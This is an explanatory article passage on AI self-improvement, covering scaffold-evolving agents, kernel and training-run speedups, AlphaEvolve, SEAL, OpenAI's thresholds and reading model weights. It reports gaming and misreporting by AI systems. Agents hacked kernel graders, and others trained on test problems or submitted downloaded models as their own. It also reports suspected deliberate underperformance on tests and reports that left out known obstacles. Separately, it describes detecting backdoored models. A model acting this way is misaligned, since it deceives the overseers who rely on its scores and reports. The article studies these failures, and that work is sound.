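The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave both systems 200 tests and 24 edits. The scaffolds in the last two rows of the table evolved on Polyglot and were then tested on the new tasks without further changes.

| Test | Start | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
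| Polyglot, 60-task subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, subset | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, subset | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

These are the strongest results so far for better-informed edits, since both systems made the same number of edits and used a similar number of tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold from the Huxley system did slightly worse than the one it started from, while the Mendel scaffold did better. Unlike the Huxley system, however, the Mendel system prioritizes testing agents on tasks that some earlier agent has failed, which changes the information available for selecting parents as well as for making edits.

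The ablations are less conclusive. The system scored 79.7% on Polyglot without the comparison across tasks and 74.6% without the comparison between lineages. Both scores are close to the Huxley system's 77.9%, so either kind of comparison alone seems to add almost nothing, while the two together add 15 points. The two comparisons may reinforce each other, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, and it would take many more to decide between these explanations.

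### Editing the rules of the process

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the archive, the formula for choosing parents, or the instructions for o1, which Zhang and colleagues wrote. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and achieves gains across domains.

A change to this procedure is much harder to test than a new editing tool. A few dozen tasks are enough to show whether the tool helps, but a procedure for improving agents can be judged only by the agents it eventually produces. One run of the Darwin system on SWE-bench cost $22,000. At that price, trying ten procedures once each would cost $220,000, and one run each would not be enough to separate a good procedure from a lucky one. Systems that change this procedure therefore have to rely on short trials or on the model's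 judgement.

Agents can also change their scaffold in the middle of a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its program while the program is running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its own tools as it works on a software issue. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) goes further and removes the fixed loop that normally determines what the model reads next. Instead, the model outputs a program, and the scaffold only executes it. The program can call tools, select what to keep from the text so far, and call the model again with whatever prompt it has put together.

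The program has to refer to its own text, since the model also reads that text on its next turn. O'Connor therefore designed a language, SPELL, with a built-in form of the quine. Running the old text again together with the new would repeat every earlier action, such as sending a message or deleting a file, so SPELL lets only the last expression in the program act on the outside world. Once the model adds a new expression at the end, the previous one becomes plain data.

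None of the six recent models tested had been trained to use SPELL, so they learned it from the prompt. Each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks from Terminal-Bench 1.1, though several models' runs often ended in errors. GPT-5.4 used SPELL mostly to discard text it no longer needed and to combine tool calls. It processed about a quarter as many tokens as it did in Codex, although the system prompt had explicitly encouraged it to save space.

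GPT-5.4 hardly ever designed anything more elaborate unprompted, so O'Connor asked it to. In one game, the program had to pass a sentence through a series of calls to the model, each rephrasing the previous version. GPT-5.4 managed this in 4 of 8 trials, and it managed an auction with three sealed bids in all 8. When its programs had to coordinate simultaneous calls, it succeeded in 9 of 24 trials, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22.

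These games test foresight better than a search over many generations does. The model cannot pick the best of 80 programs from an archive, so it has to work out beforehand what its program will do. However, the games are small and artificial, and success at them may not carry over to designing a full scaffold.

### Search or understanding

Even if only one edit in ten helps, a search through 80 edits will produce about eight useful ones, and an archive keeps them available to build on. Other edits will only appear to help. On 60 tasks, the score of an agent that solves half of them on average can have a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points, so the top scorer among 80 equally good agents might seem as much as 16 points better than it is. The Darwin system's rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be explained by this kind of chance, and its leading agents were tested on 200 tasks, which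 reduces the error. Still, a high final score is little evidence of the quality of a typical edit. Selection by score can also favour edits that exploit the tests, and later generations then inherit the reward hacking.

Models proposed the edits using general knowledge of what coding agents usually need and the log of a failure, which gives some evidence of what this agent lacks. Almost any random change to a program's characters breaks it, so 80 random changes would have produced no improvement. It is unclear how much the log contributes, because a model might have suggested the same editing tool without it.

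The ablations of the Darwin system do not test how much the improvement depends on diagnosing the agent's own faults. They vary who makes the edit and which parent it starts from, but the editor always receives a proposal based on a real failure. The comparison between the Mendel and Huxley systems comes closer, since it varies the evidence behind the edit. A cleaner experiment would use the same parents and give one group of editors the parent's own logs, a second group the logs of an unrelated agent, and a third no logs. It would then compare all the children before any selection. If the first group's children did no better than the others, the improvement would come more from general knowledge and search than from diagnosis.

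The language model stays the same throughout these experiments. Editing the scaffold can help the model find the right file, detect an empty answer or try again, but these improvements don't last once the scaffold is removed. The effect can still be large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, for example, rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The effect is largest when the original scaffold is poor. The Darwin system started with a deliberately simple agent, gained 30 points and ended about level with an agent designed by people. The Huxley system's longer run started with a better agent and gained 8 points after 8,000 tests.

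This pattern suggests that gains from the scaffold will level off as the obvious faults disappear, unless the model changes too. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the runs used different models and tasks, and nobody has continued one for long enough to find out. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their system would have kept improving in a longer run. The Mendel scaffold reached 96.9% on Polyglot with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so that benchmark leaves little room for further gains.

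The next run of the Darwin system could collect better evidence of understanding with little extra work. Currently, o1 fills in a form with five fields: a summary of the log, possible improvements, one proposal, advice on implementing it and a description of the problem. The form has no field for predicting which failed tasks the change should fix or which solved tasks it might break. If one were added, the tests that already follow each edit would show whether the prediction was right.

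## Improving the code that trains and runs models

Editing a scaffold doesn't change the model. Changing the training code can produce better weights, and changing the code that runs the model can reduce the compute needed for every answer. The code is short enough for an agent to read, but it is harder to tell whether a change helped, because that often requires an experiment that takes hours or, for a large model, months.

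Developers have tested agents on four kinds of work with this code:

| Task | What the model is given | What it returns | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels | A correct program for one calculation on a chip | A replacement program | Running time, provided the output stays the same |
| Shorter training runs | A complete training program and a target loss | A changed training program | Time until the trained model reaches the target |
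| Better further training | A trained model, a task and a limited time on a processor | New weights | Score on held-out problems |
| Finding the cause of a failure | The code and logs of an experiment that went wrong | An explanation | Whether it names the true cause |

### Faster kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. Chips can often multiply numbers faster than they can fetch them from main memory, so a kernel's speed depends heavily on how it moves data.

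Multiplying two n × n matrices produces n² numbers, each of which depends on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. A kernel that fetches the row and column again for each result reads 2n³ numbers in total. A better kernel computes the result in square tiles, each b numbers wide, and keeps what it needs for a tile in the chip's small, fast memory. It uses each number it fetches for b results, which reduces the total to 2n³/b. For n = 4,096, that is 137 billion reads without tiles and about 1.1 billion with tiles 128 wide. Larger tiles would save more reads, but they have to fit in the fast memory, and there must be enough of them to keep the whole chip busy. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, and engineers usually find it by timing different sizes.

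KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford University released in early 2025, tests models on 250 tasks of this sort. Its score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as a reference version. If a model writes correct kernels for 7 of 10 tasks, and 4 of those kernels are faster than the reference, including 1 that is more than twice as fast, then fast_1 is 0.4 and fast_2 is 0.1. The best models at the time matched the reference on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

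Checking that a kernel is correct takes more care than it seems. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a test has to accept small differences. If the right answers are all close to zero, a kernel that skips the calculation and returns zeros will pass.

Models have exploited flaws in the programs that grade their kernels. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that it said had made some kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon noticed that some of these kernels did not do the full calculation, and Sakana AI acknowledged that the agent had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to get around the correctness check. A few months later METR described a kernel that OpenAI's o3 had submitted in one of its tests. The kernel searched the running grading program for the answer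 the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a step the grader needed to measure the time correctly. Writing this kernel took a good understanding of the grading program, but it did not make any model faster.

### AlphaEvolve

The first well-documented case of a model speeding up the training of its own family is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. It is a search program around Google's Gemini models, and it works in a loop:

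1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns a score.
2. AlphaEvolve draws an earlier version from its database, together with a few other good ones, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes, usually as passages of code to find and replace.
4. The evaluation function runs the changed program.
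5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the next round begins.

In the published work, AlphaEvolve used the small, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate most of the proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate fewer but better ones. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of versions and selects among them by score. But AlphaEvolve changes whatever program the engineer supplies and doesn't change its own scaffold.

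One such program chose the tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. Google's engineers had written rules that took the shapes of two matrices and returned a tile size, and AlphaEvolve searched for better rules. Tile size affects only the order of the calculation, so new rules could not make the product wrong, and the evaluation function only had to measure time. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half for the final test. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' version, and Google reports that this shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

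The difference between 23% and 1% follows from how little of the training time the kernel takes up. If a part of a program accounts for a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the new time divided by the old is

1 − f + f/s.

With s = 1.23 and a total saving of 1%, f is about 5%, so even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. The estimate is rough because the 23% is an average over shapes that do not all occur equally often, but it shows why large gains on single kernels tend to produce smaller gains in a complete system.

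AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention step, about 32% faster in the version Google used to run a large model on graphics processors. The kernel was already highly optimized, and AlphaEvolve changed its low-level, compiler-generated code, which people seldom edit. Because a change could have introduced errors, the researchers compared outputs on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every input.

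These results are Google's own, and nobody outside the company can time Gemini's training. They are still more credible than most claims of self-improvement, because Google used the new tiling rules in training, where an error or a slowdown would have cost it money. Specialists had also built the baseline, whereas the Darwin system began with a deliberately simple agent. Google says the work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

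Gemini slightly reduced the training time of later Gemini models, which is a modest case of recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said one round of feedback took months. If ten generations in a row each cut training time by another 1%, training would take about 10% less time.

### Shorter training runs

A training program can be changed much more freely than a kernel, which must keep producing the same numbers. The changed program may produce quite different weights, as long as the final model is good enough, so it can use a different rule for updating the weights, a different architecture or less precise arithmetic.

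In 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan turned this into a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants all use the same eight processors to train a small language model until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28, about the same as guessing among 27 equally likely tokens. The starting program took 45 minutes, and by the middle of 2025 the record was under three minutes. Because the final loss varies slightly between runs, contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average reaches the target.

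The contest left a complete history of what worked, and researchers at Meta used it to test agents in June 2025. In each of 19 tasks, the agent got one record-holding program and had to match the speed of the next record. In some trials it also got hints, up to a full description of the improvement. Even with these hints, the models of the time often failed. To implement a described idea, an agent has to fit it into code that already contains many other changes, and a small mistake can make training slower or unstable without causing an error message.

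In a similar test, Anthropic gives a new model the code that trains a small language model on a CPU, without graphics chips, and asks for the fastest possible version. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 16.5 times in November, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

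A program that can be made 52 times as fast was running at less than 2% of its possible speed, so the task measures how well a model removes waste. Code that a company uses for its largest training runs has far less waste to remove. AlphaEvolve's 1% speed-up on Gemini and Claude's 52-fold speed-up are therefore both accurate but not comparable.

The human figure is for a speed-up of 4, which Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed by a wide margin. The hours can't simply be multiplied by 13 to get the time for a speed-up of 52, because the later steps may be much harder than the earlier ones, or one good idea may account for most of them. Comparisons with people also depend on the time limit. In RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that METR published in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead,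 and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but a comparison at a single time limit would still hide a pattern like this. On one of the tasks, an agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did.

In the Anthropic series, the task stayed the same for almost a year while the result rose by a factor of about 17. Newer models may have seen more discussion of such optimizations in their training data, but general familiarity with fast code would also be useful in real work.

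### Better further training

Developers train a model further to make it follow instructions or to improve it at a particular kind of task. An AI agent doing this work has to find or write training examples, choose a method, and decide when to stop. PostTrainBench, introduced by researchers in Tübingen, gives an agent a small open-weight model that has learned only to continue text, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on one processor. In results from early 2026, the models trained by the best agent scored 23.2% on average, while the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%. Agents could do better than the developers on single skills. One agent raised a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

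Those developers had far more than ten hours and were building a general-purpose model, so neither comparison is quite fair. The researchers also caught some agents training on the test problems, and others downloading the developer's finished model and submitting it as their own.

In these tasks the agent trains another model. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a method in June 2025, Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), in which a model instead writes the data for its own further training. In the main experiment, the model reads a short passage and writes notes on what follows from it. For example, if the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might write that work began in 1924. The training code then updates the model's weights by ordinary gradient training on these notes, and the updated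 model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The model also learns to write better notes. For each passage it writes several sets, and a separate copy of the model trains on each one. Sets that lead to better answers earn a reward, and the researchers train the original model to write more like them. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

| Training data | Correct answers |
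|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and notes by the original model | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and notes by the model after SEAL | 47.0% |

About half of the gain came from having notes at all and the other half from learning to write them. The small model became roughly as good as GPT-4.1 at writing training data for itself. This is a narrow form of self-knowledge. The model learned what kind of text changes its weights usefully only because the researchers tried many sets of notes on it and rewarded the ones that worked. It never has to predict how a set of notes will affect its weights or explain why one set works better than another.

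A second experiment used visual puzzles in which the model must find the rule that turns one grid of colours into another. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, chose settings for its own training, such as the learning rate and which variations of the examples to add. Its choices led to a correct solution in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practised making these choices. However, there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had selected them because a model of this size could solve them with the right training.

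A serious weakness of SEAL is that the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones. Gradient training on new notes changes weights that the old facts depend on, and nothing in the method protects those weights. In terms of the five tests, SEAL makes an improvement that holds on new questions about a passage, but it has no way to predict what else the change will damage.

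A recent result with a much stronger model shows another way training can go wrong. In November 2026, Dmitry Rybin gave GPT-6.2 Astra a network with 4.6 million weights that classifies small photographs. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) reports that he posed the purely mathematical problem of finding weights that minimize the loss on the training photographs plus a small penalty for large weights. Astra did this without a graphics processor or the usual gradient methods, and the network learned to classify every training photograph correctly. It classified only 70% of new photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a normally trained network, and it got worse on new photographs while the quantity Astra was minimizing improved.

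Astra did what Rybin had asked, so this was not reward hacking. But it is a warning for automated training research, where an agent works for hours to improve a number that someone chose beforehand. People who train networks know that the lowest training loss seldom gives the best network, so they watch the results on held-out data. A follow-up could test whether Astra would have raised the issue if Rybin had told it what the network was for.

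### Finding out why an experiment failed

Researchers spend much of their time on experiments that go wrong for reasons that aren't obvious at first. Suppose a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Soon afterwards the training loss drops from 2.4 to 2.1, but the loss on held-out text hardly moves. One possible cause is that the restart also reset the order of the data, so the model is predicting the training texts better because it is reading them a second time.

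A good diagnosis leads to further predictions. If this one is right, the log of data files will show a repetition, and saving the program's position in the data will make the drop disappear. If the held-out loss had fallen as well, the explanation would be wrong. Like Scale Labs' questions about large programs, the task tests whether a model can explain behaviour and locate its cause. Trial and error is no help, because the model has to reason from the evidence of one failed experiment.

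OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025 included an early test of this kind, with 20 real problems from the company's research that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5 solved almost none of them. Agents seem to have become more useful since then. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by September 2026 they were doing some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams at OpenAI used to do, although people still set the priorities and assessed the results.

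### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the document in which the company sets out which capabilities could cause severe harm and what safeguards they call for. One of the categories it tracks is AI self-improvement, with two thresholds. In the version of April 2025, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Critical means "fully automated AI R&D", and either of two signs is enough:

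- "a superhuman research-scientist agent";
- an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and at a rate that the company can keep up for several months.

In the summer of 2026 no model in the GPT-5.6 family had reached High, as OpenAI stated in their system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the card at length on thezvi, quotes its descriptions of the five tests:

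- *Internal Research Debugging* gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and asks for the cause.
- *KernelGen 1P* asks for a kernel that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version and gives the same output. There must be much less public code for this chip than for common graphics processors, so a model can rely less on memory.
- *NanoGPT* asks the model to shorten the training of a small language model from scratch to a given level of accuracy.
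- *PostTrainBench Lite* asks it to improve a trained model at a given task within fixed limits on time and computing power.
- *MLE-Bench Revised* has it train a model on data from a machine learning competition. The score depends on the trained model's predictions for held-out examples, ranked against reference solutions.

The card puts the first two tests in an "Initial Stage" and the other three in a "Secondary Stage". Roughly, the first stage covers single problems and the second covers complete research engineering projects, in which the model has to plan experiments, run them and decide what to try next. The last test is derived from MLE-bench, which OpenAI built in 2024 from 75 competitions on the website Kaggle. At the time, the best system earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them.

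Mowshowitz singles out Astra's NanoGPT result as a huge jump, but he found very little difference between Astra and Sol on OpenAI's version of a general capability index. If he is right, their different ratings can't rest on general ability alone. They make more sense as a judgement about research engineering, where a model has to keep a long series of experiments going. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps, as they do in tracing a long program, so the weaker model would need much more supervision, which is what the definition of High is about.

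OpenAI calls Astra the first model it is releasing externally at this level, which doesn't rule out that an internal model reached it earlier.

### What a company's own tests can establish

None of the five tests measures what the definition of High describes, which is the model's effect on OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024. To measure that, the company would have to compare similar projects done with and without the model. METR's trial with software developers showed how hard this is, and how wrong people can be about the time AI saves them. Good scores on kernels and short training runs make a large effect on research more likely, but someone still has to judge whether the model qualifies as High. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a full picture, but adequate when combined with what OpenAI's staff see in daily use.

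A company has advantages as a tester because it can use problems from its own failed experiments, which nobody could have discussed online, and it knows how its researchers work. But outsiders can't inspect the problems or repeat the tests. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found many broken tasks, which engineers could identify because both benchmarks were open to inspection. An internal benchmark may have just as many broken tasks.

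OpenAI has conflicting incentives. A High rating obliges it to add safeguards, which is a reason to avoid one, but claiming that its model speeds up AI research is good advertising. The same goes for Anthropic's factor of 52. These incentives are a reason to be suspicious of such figures, but not to assume that they are too high.

The same system card also shows how much an outside test can add. OpenAI's own biological tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements in its own evaluation. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra detected some tests and deliberately underperformed. This is speculation, but the card reports that the new Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. If a model can detect a test, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, though a high score is harder to fake if the grading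 is sound.

One danger the card discusses is that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or give researchers "misleading accounts of experiments". Such work could pass for ordinary research and still affect how the company judges later models. A milder version of this problem has already appeared. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Such omissions matter more in research than in website repair, because the report is often the main product of research and the missing obstacle may be why the result is wrong.

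### Speed and understanding

To speed up a kernel, an agent has to understand the chip and the arithmetic, but not what the model uses the kernel for. The tile-size rules that AlphaEvolve improved would work equally well if Gemini's weights were random numbers, because the multiplications would take the same time. The same is true of any change that is supposed to preserve the output, and such changes make up much of the engineering in a large AI system.

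Shortening a training run takes more knowledge, because an agent needs some idea of how networks learn to predict that a different update rule will reach a loss of 3.28 sooner. But this knowledge is about training in general, and even among people it is mostly empirical. The speedrun contestants kept what worked, often without a theory of why it did. Knowing that a model has a loss of 3.28 also tells us almost nothing about its behaviour. Two models can have the same average loss while one is better at arithmetic and the other at French, and the contest counts them as equal.

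Human researchers built today's models with only a slight understanding of the weights, so an AI system could presumably build better ones in the same way. Recursive self-improvement therefore does not seem to require a system that understands itself. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires progress at five times the speed, but it does not require any person or model to be able to explain the result.

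The reply is weaker for faults that don't show up in the loss. If a model flatters its users or gives wrong answers to one type of question, faster training will produce another model with the same fault sooner. Further training on well-chosen examples may correct the fault, but SEAL shows how easily that damages something else. To predict what a correction will change, an agent would need to know which weights are responsible for the fault, and neither the training code nor its logs contain that information.

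## Reading and editing a model's weights

A program can print every weight in a model's file, including the ones that cause a fault. But a reader who sees a single weight, such as 0.0371, learns almost nothing about what the model does with it.

### Why weights are hard to read

Even the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so two networks can behave identically even if their weight files look unrelated.

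A deeper problem is that a model stores many things in the same numbers. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains that a trained network spreads even simple concepts over many units, and that one unit often helps represent several concepts. Researchers call the second effect superposition.

Suppose a model keeps track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about cooking and whether it is a list. If its hidden state has only two numbers, it can still give each feature a direction:

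- French: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- list: (−0.5, −0.87)

The model records a feature by adding its direction to the hidden state. To check for the feature later, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the two products and ignores a negative result. If the text is in French and has neither of the other features, the hidden state is (1, 0) and the checks give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the model detects only French. For a French recipe in prose, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model still detects the right two features, but at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions add up to zero and the model detects none of them.

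This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. It works even better in a real hidden state, because thousands of numbers leave room for a great many almost perpendicular directions. But the first number holds part of each of the three features, so the weights that read or write it affect all three.

### What people can recover

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what program a network has learned. Some of their clearest results concern attention heads, which run in parallel within a layer, each with its own weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) explains that one combination of a head's matrices determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and another determines what it then writes. Researchers can multiply these matrices together without running the model, and so recognise a copying head, which raises the score of whatever token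 it attends to.

Researchers have also learned how attention heads in different layers work together. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" comes up again, many models use a pair of heads to predict "Potter". The first head records at each token which token came before it. The second, called an induction head, finds the token recorded as following "Harry" and copies it.

Most other methods need activations as well as weights. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers have used these networks to find millions of features. They have also found single directions in the hidden states that control a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and changed the behaviour by removing the direction.

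Nobody has a complete account of how a large model works. OpenAI has built a model that is easier to read, in which most of the weights are zero. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, told MIT Technology Review that the model was at best as capable as GPT-1, which dates from 2018.

### Weakening one direction

Suppose a researcher wants to weaken a direction that goes with a fault, such as answers that never end. One way to find it is to average the hidden states over answers that finish, do the same for answers that do not, and take the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is the direction u. Each layer adds its results to the hidden state through output matrices. If W is one of these, the edit replaces it with

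W − αuuᵀW.

Where W would have written a vector y, the edited matrix writes y − α(u·y)u. The number u·y measures how far y points along u, and α is the share of this part that the edit removes. Here is an example with two rows and two columns:

```
W  = [2  1]     u = [0.6]     α = 0.5
     [1  3]         [0.8]

uᵀW       = [2  3]

uuᵀW      = [1.2  1.8]
            [1.6  2.4]

W − αuuᵀW = [1.4  0.1]
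            [0.2  1.8]
```

For the input (1, 0), the original matrix outputs (2, 1) and the edited one outputs (1.4, 0.2). The part along u falls from 2 to 1, as intended, and the part along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1. The edit changes all four weights, though, so someone comparing the two matrices number by number would have trouble seeing that it affects only one direction.

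The formula guarantees what this matrix will write, but someone has to run the edited model to find out how it will behave. Later layers may use u for something else, and because of superposition, u may overlap with features unrelated to the fault.

### Recognising a network

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave a language model, GPT-6 Astra, the weights of small networks and asked it to identify them, repair them or write new ones. They called their results early, and most are based on one to four attempts. The replications and extensions are preprints from the same month, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

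In the first experiment, Astra had no tools and saw only the printed weights of four networks. It correctly named the game each network had learned to play: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this in a three-day sprint. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game every time. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so they had got their earlier answers from the weights.

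These networks are unusually easy to recognise. Their inputs form a grid of 10 × 10 cells, with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If the player never enters a cell, gradient training never changes the weights for that input, and they stay small. The sizes of the first layer's weights therefore map where things happened in the game. In Breakout, the player's channel has a strip of larger weights along the bottom, where the paddle moves. A few lines of ordinary code can draw this map, and people can recognise the games from it too.

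To test whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. In one, a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and identified the game in each of three runs, but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In a game about a falling asteroid, it described the layout almost perfectly but missed that the spaceship below was firing the obstacles, and it misidentified the game as Frogger. On the test of explaining behaviour, Astra got the places right but most of the mechanics wrong.

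Kundu's replication with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests a similar division between what a network computes and what it learned from. He gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Latin letters. Claude's list of copying heads included the right one in all 15 runs, but it gave "English" as the training language every time. Astra had named the language correctly in all six of MIT's runs. Claude did recognise all 10 untrained networks that Kundu included as a control, so it was not inventing a purpose for every network it was given.

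Finding a hidden fault is harder still. Goworek and colleagues trained two language models with 190 million weights, one of them on poisoned data that made it produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra, which could open the files but not run code, identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When the model was instead poisoned by a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. It never found the keyword. In the easier case, it based its choice on certain rare tokens that had trained weights in only one of the models, and it mistook them for the keyword. Those weights had probably been trained because the gibberish used the whole vocabulary.

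Two experiments tested whether AI systems could detect flattery, a fault that is hard to see in a model's loss. In each pair of small Gemma 3 models, one had learned to flatter its users. Astra failed to identify the flattering model from the weights alone in four attempts, but succeeded for all three pairs when it could also see which words the models attended to. Claude identified the flattering model from the weights in 6 of 6 attempts. These results show only that the systems could tell the two models apart, and removing the flattery would require knowing which weights produce it.

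### Writing a network from nothing

MIT also asked Astra to write all the weights of a network in a single reply, with no way to run code or test the result. For Breakout, Astra was given the rules, the game's source code and an empty network with 20,486 weights. The network it wrote scored 517, while a network of the same shape trained for 500 million steps scored 25. At the Turing Institute, three of Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, where the network it wrote for the standard game scored almost nothing. It had therefore worked from the game's code rather than from memory.

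The trained network was a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite other researchers who scored 679 with a well-tuned version of the same training method, although the scores may not be directly comparable. The written network is still impressive because it is a readable program. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero. Two units detect the ball's direction, four others compute the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Two models independently translated the network back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested.

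Astra seems to have designed a program first and then expressed it in weights. Earlier models could design the program but not express it in weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program for Breakout that scored 580, while its networks scored about 31. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) supports this explanation with networks for unpublished games. It also found the same pattern in transformers written for language tasks, where 99% of the parameters were exactly zero. Kundu found that every control network Claude wrote or repaired in one reply followed a textbook method.

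Many tasks have no such program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, it designed one with detectors for strokes and loops, which classified 50% of the test images correctly. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82% right, and an ordinary trained network gets 97%. Language is much more like handwriting than like Breakout in this respect. Each unit in the written networks has a single function, so they avoid superposition. This makes reading them back poor preparation for reading a trained language model.

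### Stopping endless repetition

MIT's best-known result was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a trained language model with about 800 million weights that reasons in writing before it answers. On math problems, the model often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, but could not use gradient training. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine.

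Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the multilayer perceptrons of layers 15 and 19 add to the hidden state. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns in each layer's output matrix, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Kundu later gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model and a similar task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each edit. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, GSM8K has easier word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

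| Test | Before Astra's edit | After | Before Claude's edit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 | 6.7 | 58.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 67.1 | 11.6 | 68.2 |
| IFEval | 21.0 | 62.3 | 22.2 | 54.2 |

Astra's edit reduced the share of MATH-500 answers cut off at the length limit from 93.0% to 33.1%. A cut-off answer is rarely correct, so the unedited model could not have scored much above 7%, regardless of its math ability. The gain therefore came from letting the model finish calculations it could already do.

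A second model, Gemma 3 270M, served as a check on this explanation because it is also bad at math but rarely repeats itself. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that Astra raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, which was not a significant gain. Claude did no better in Kundu's replication. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, and neither editor found a change that corrected them.

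### Whether a simpler fix would do

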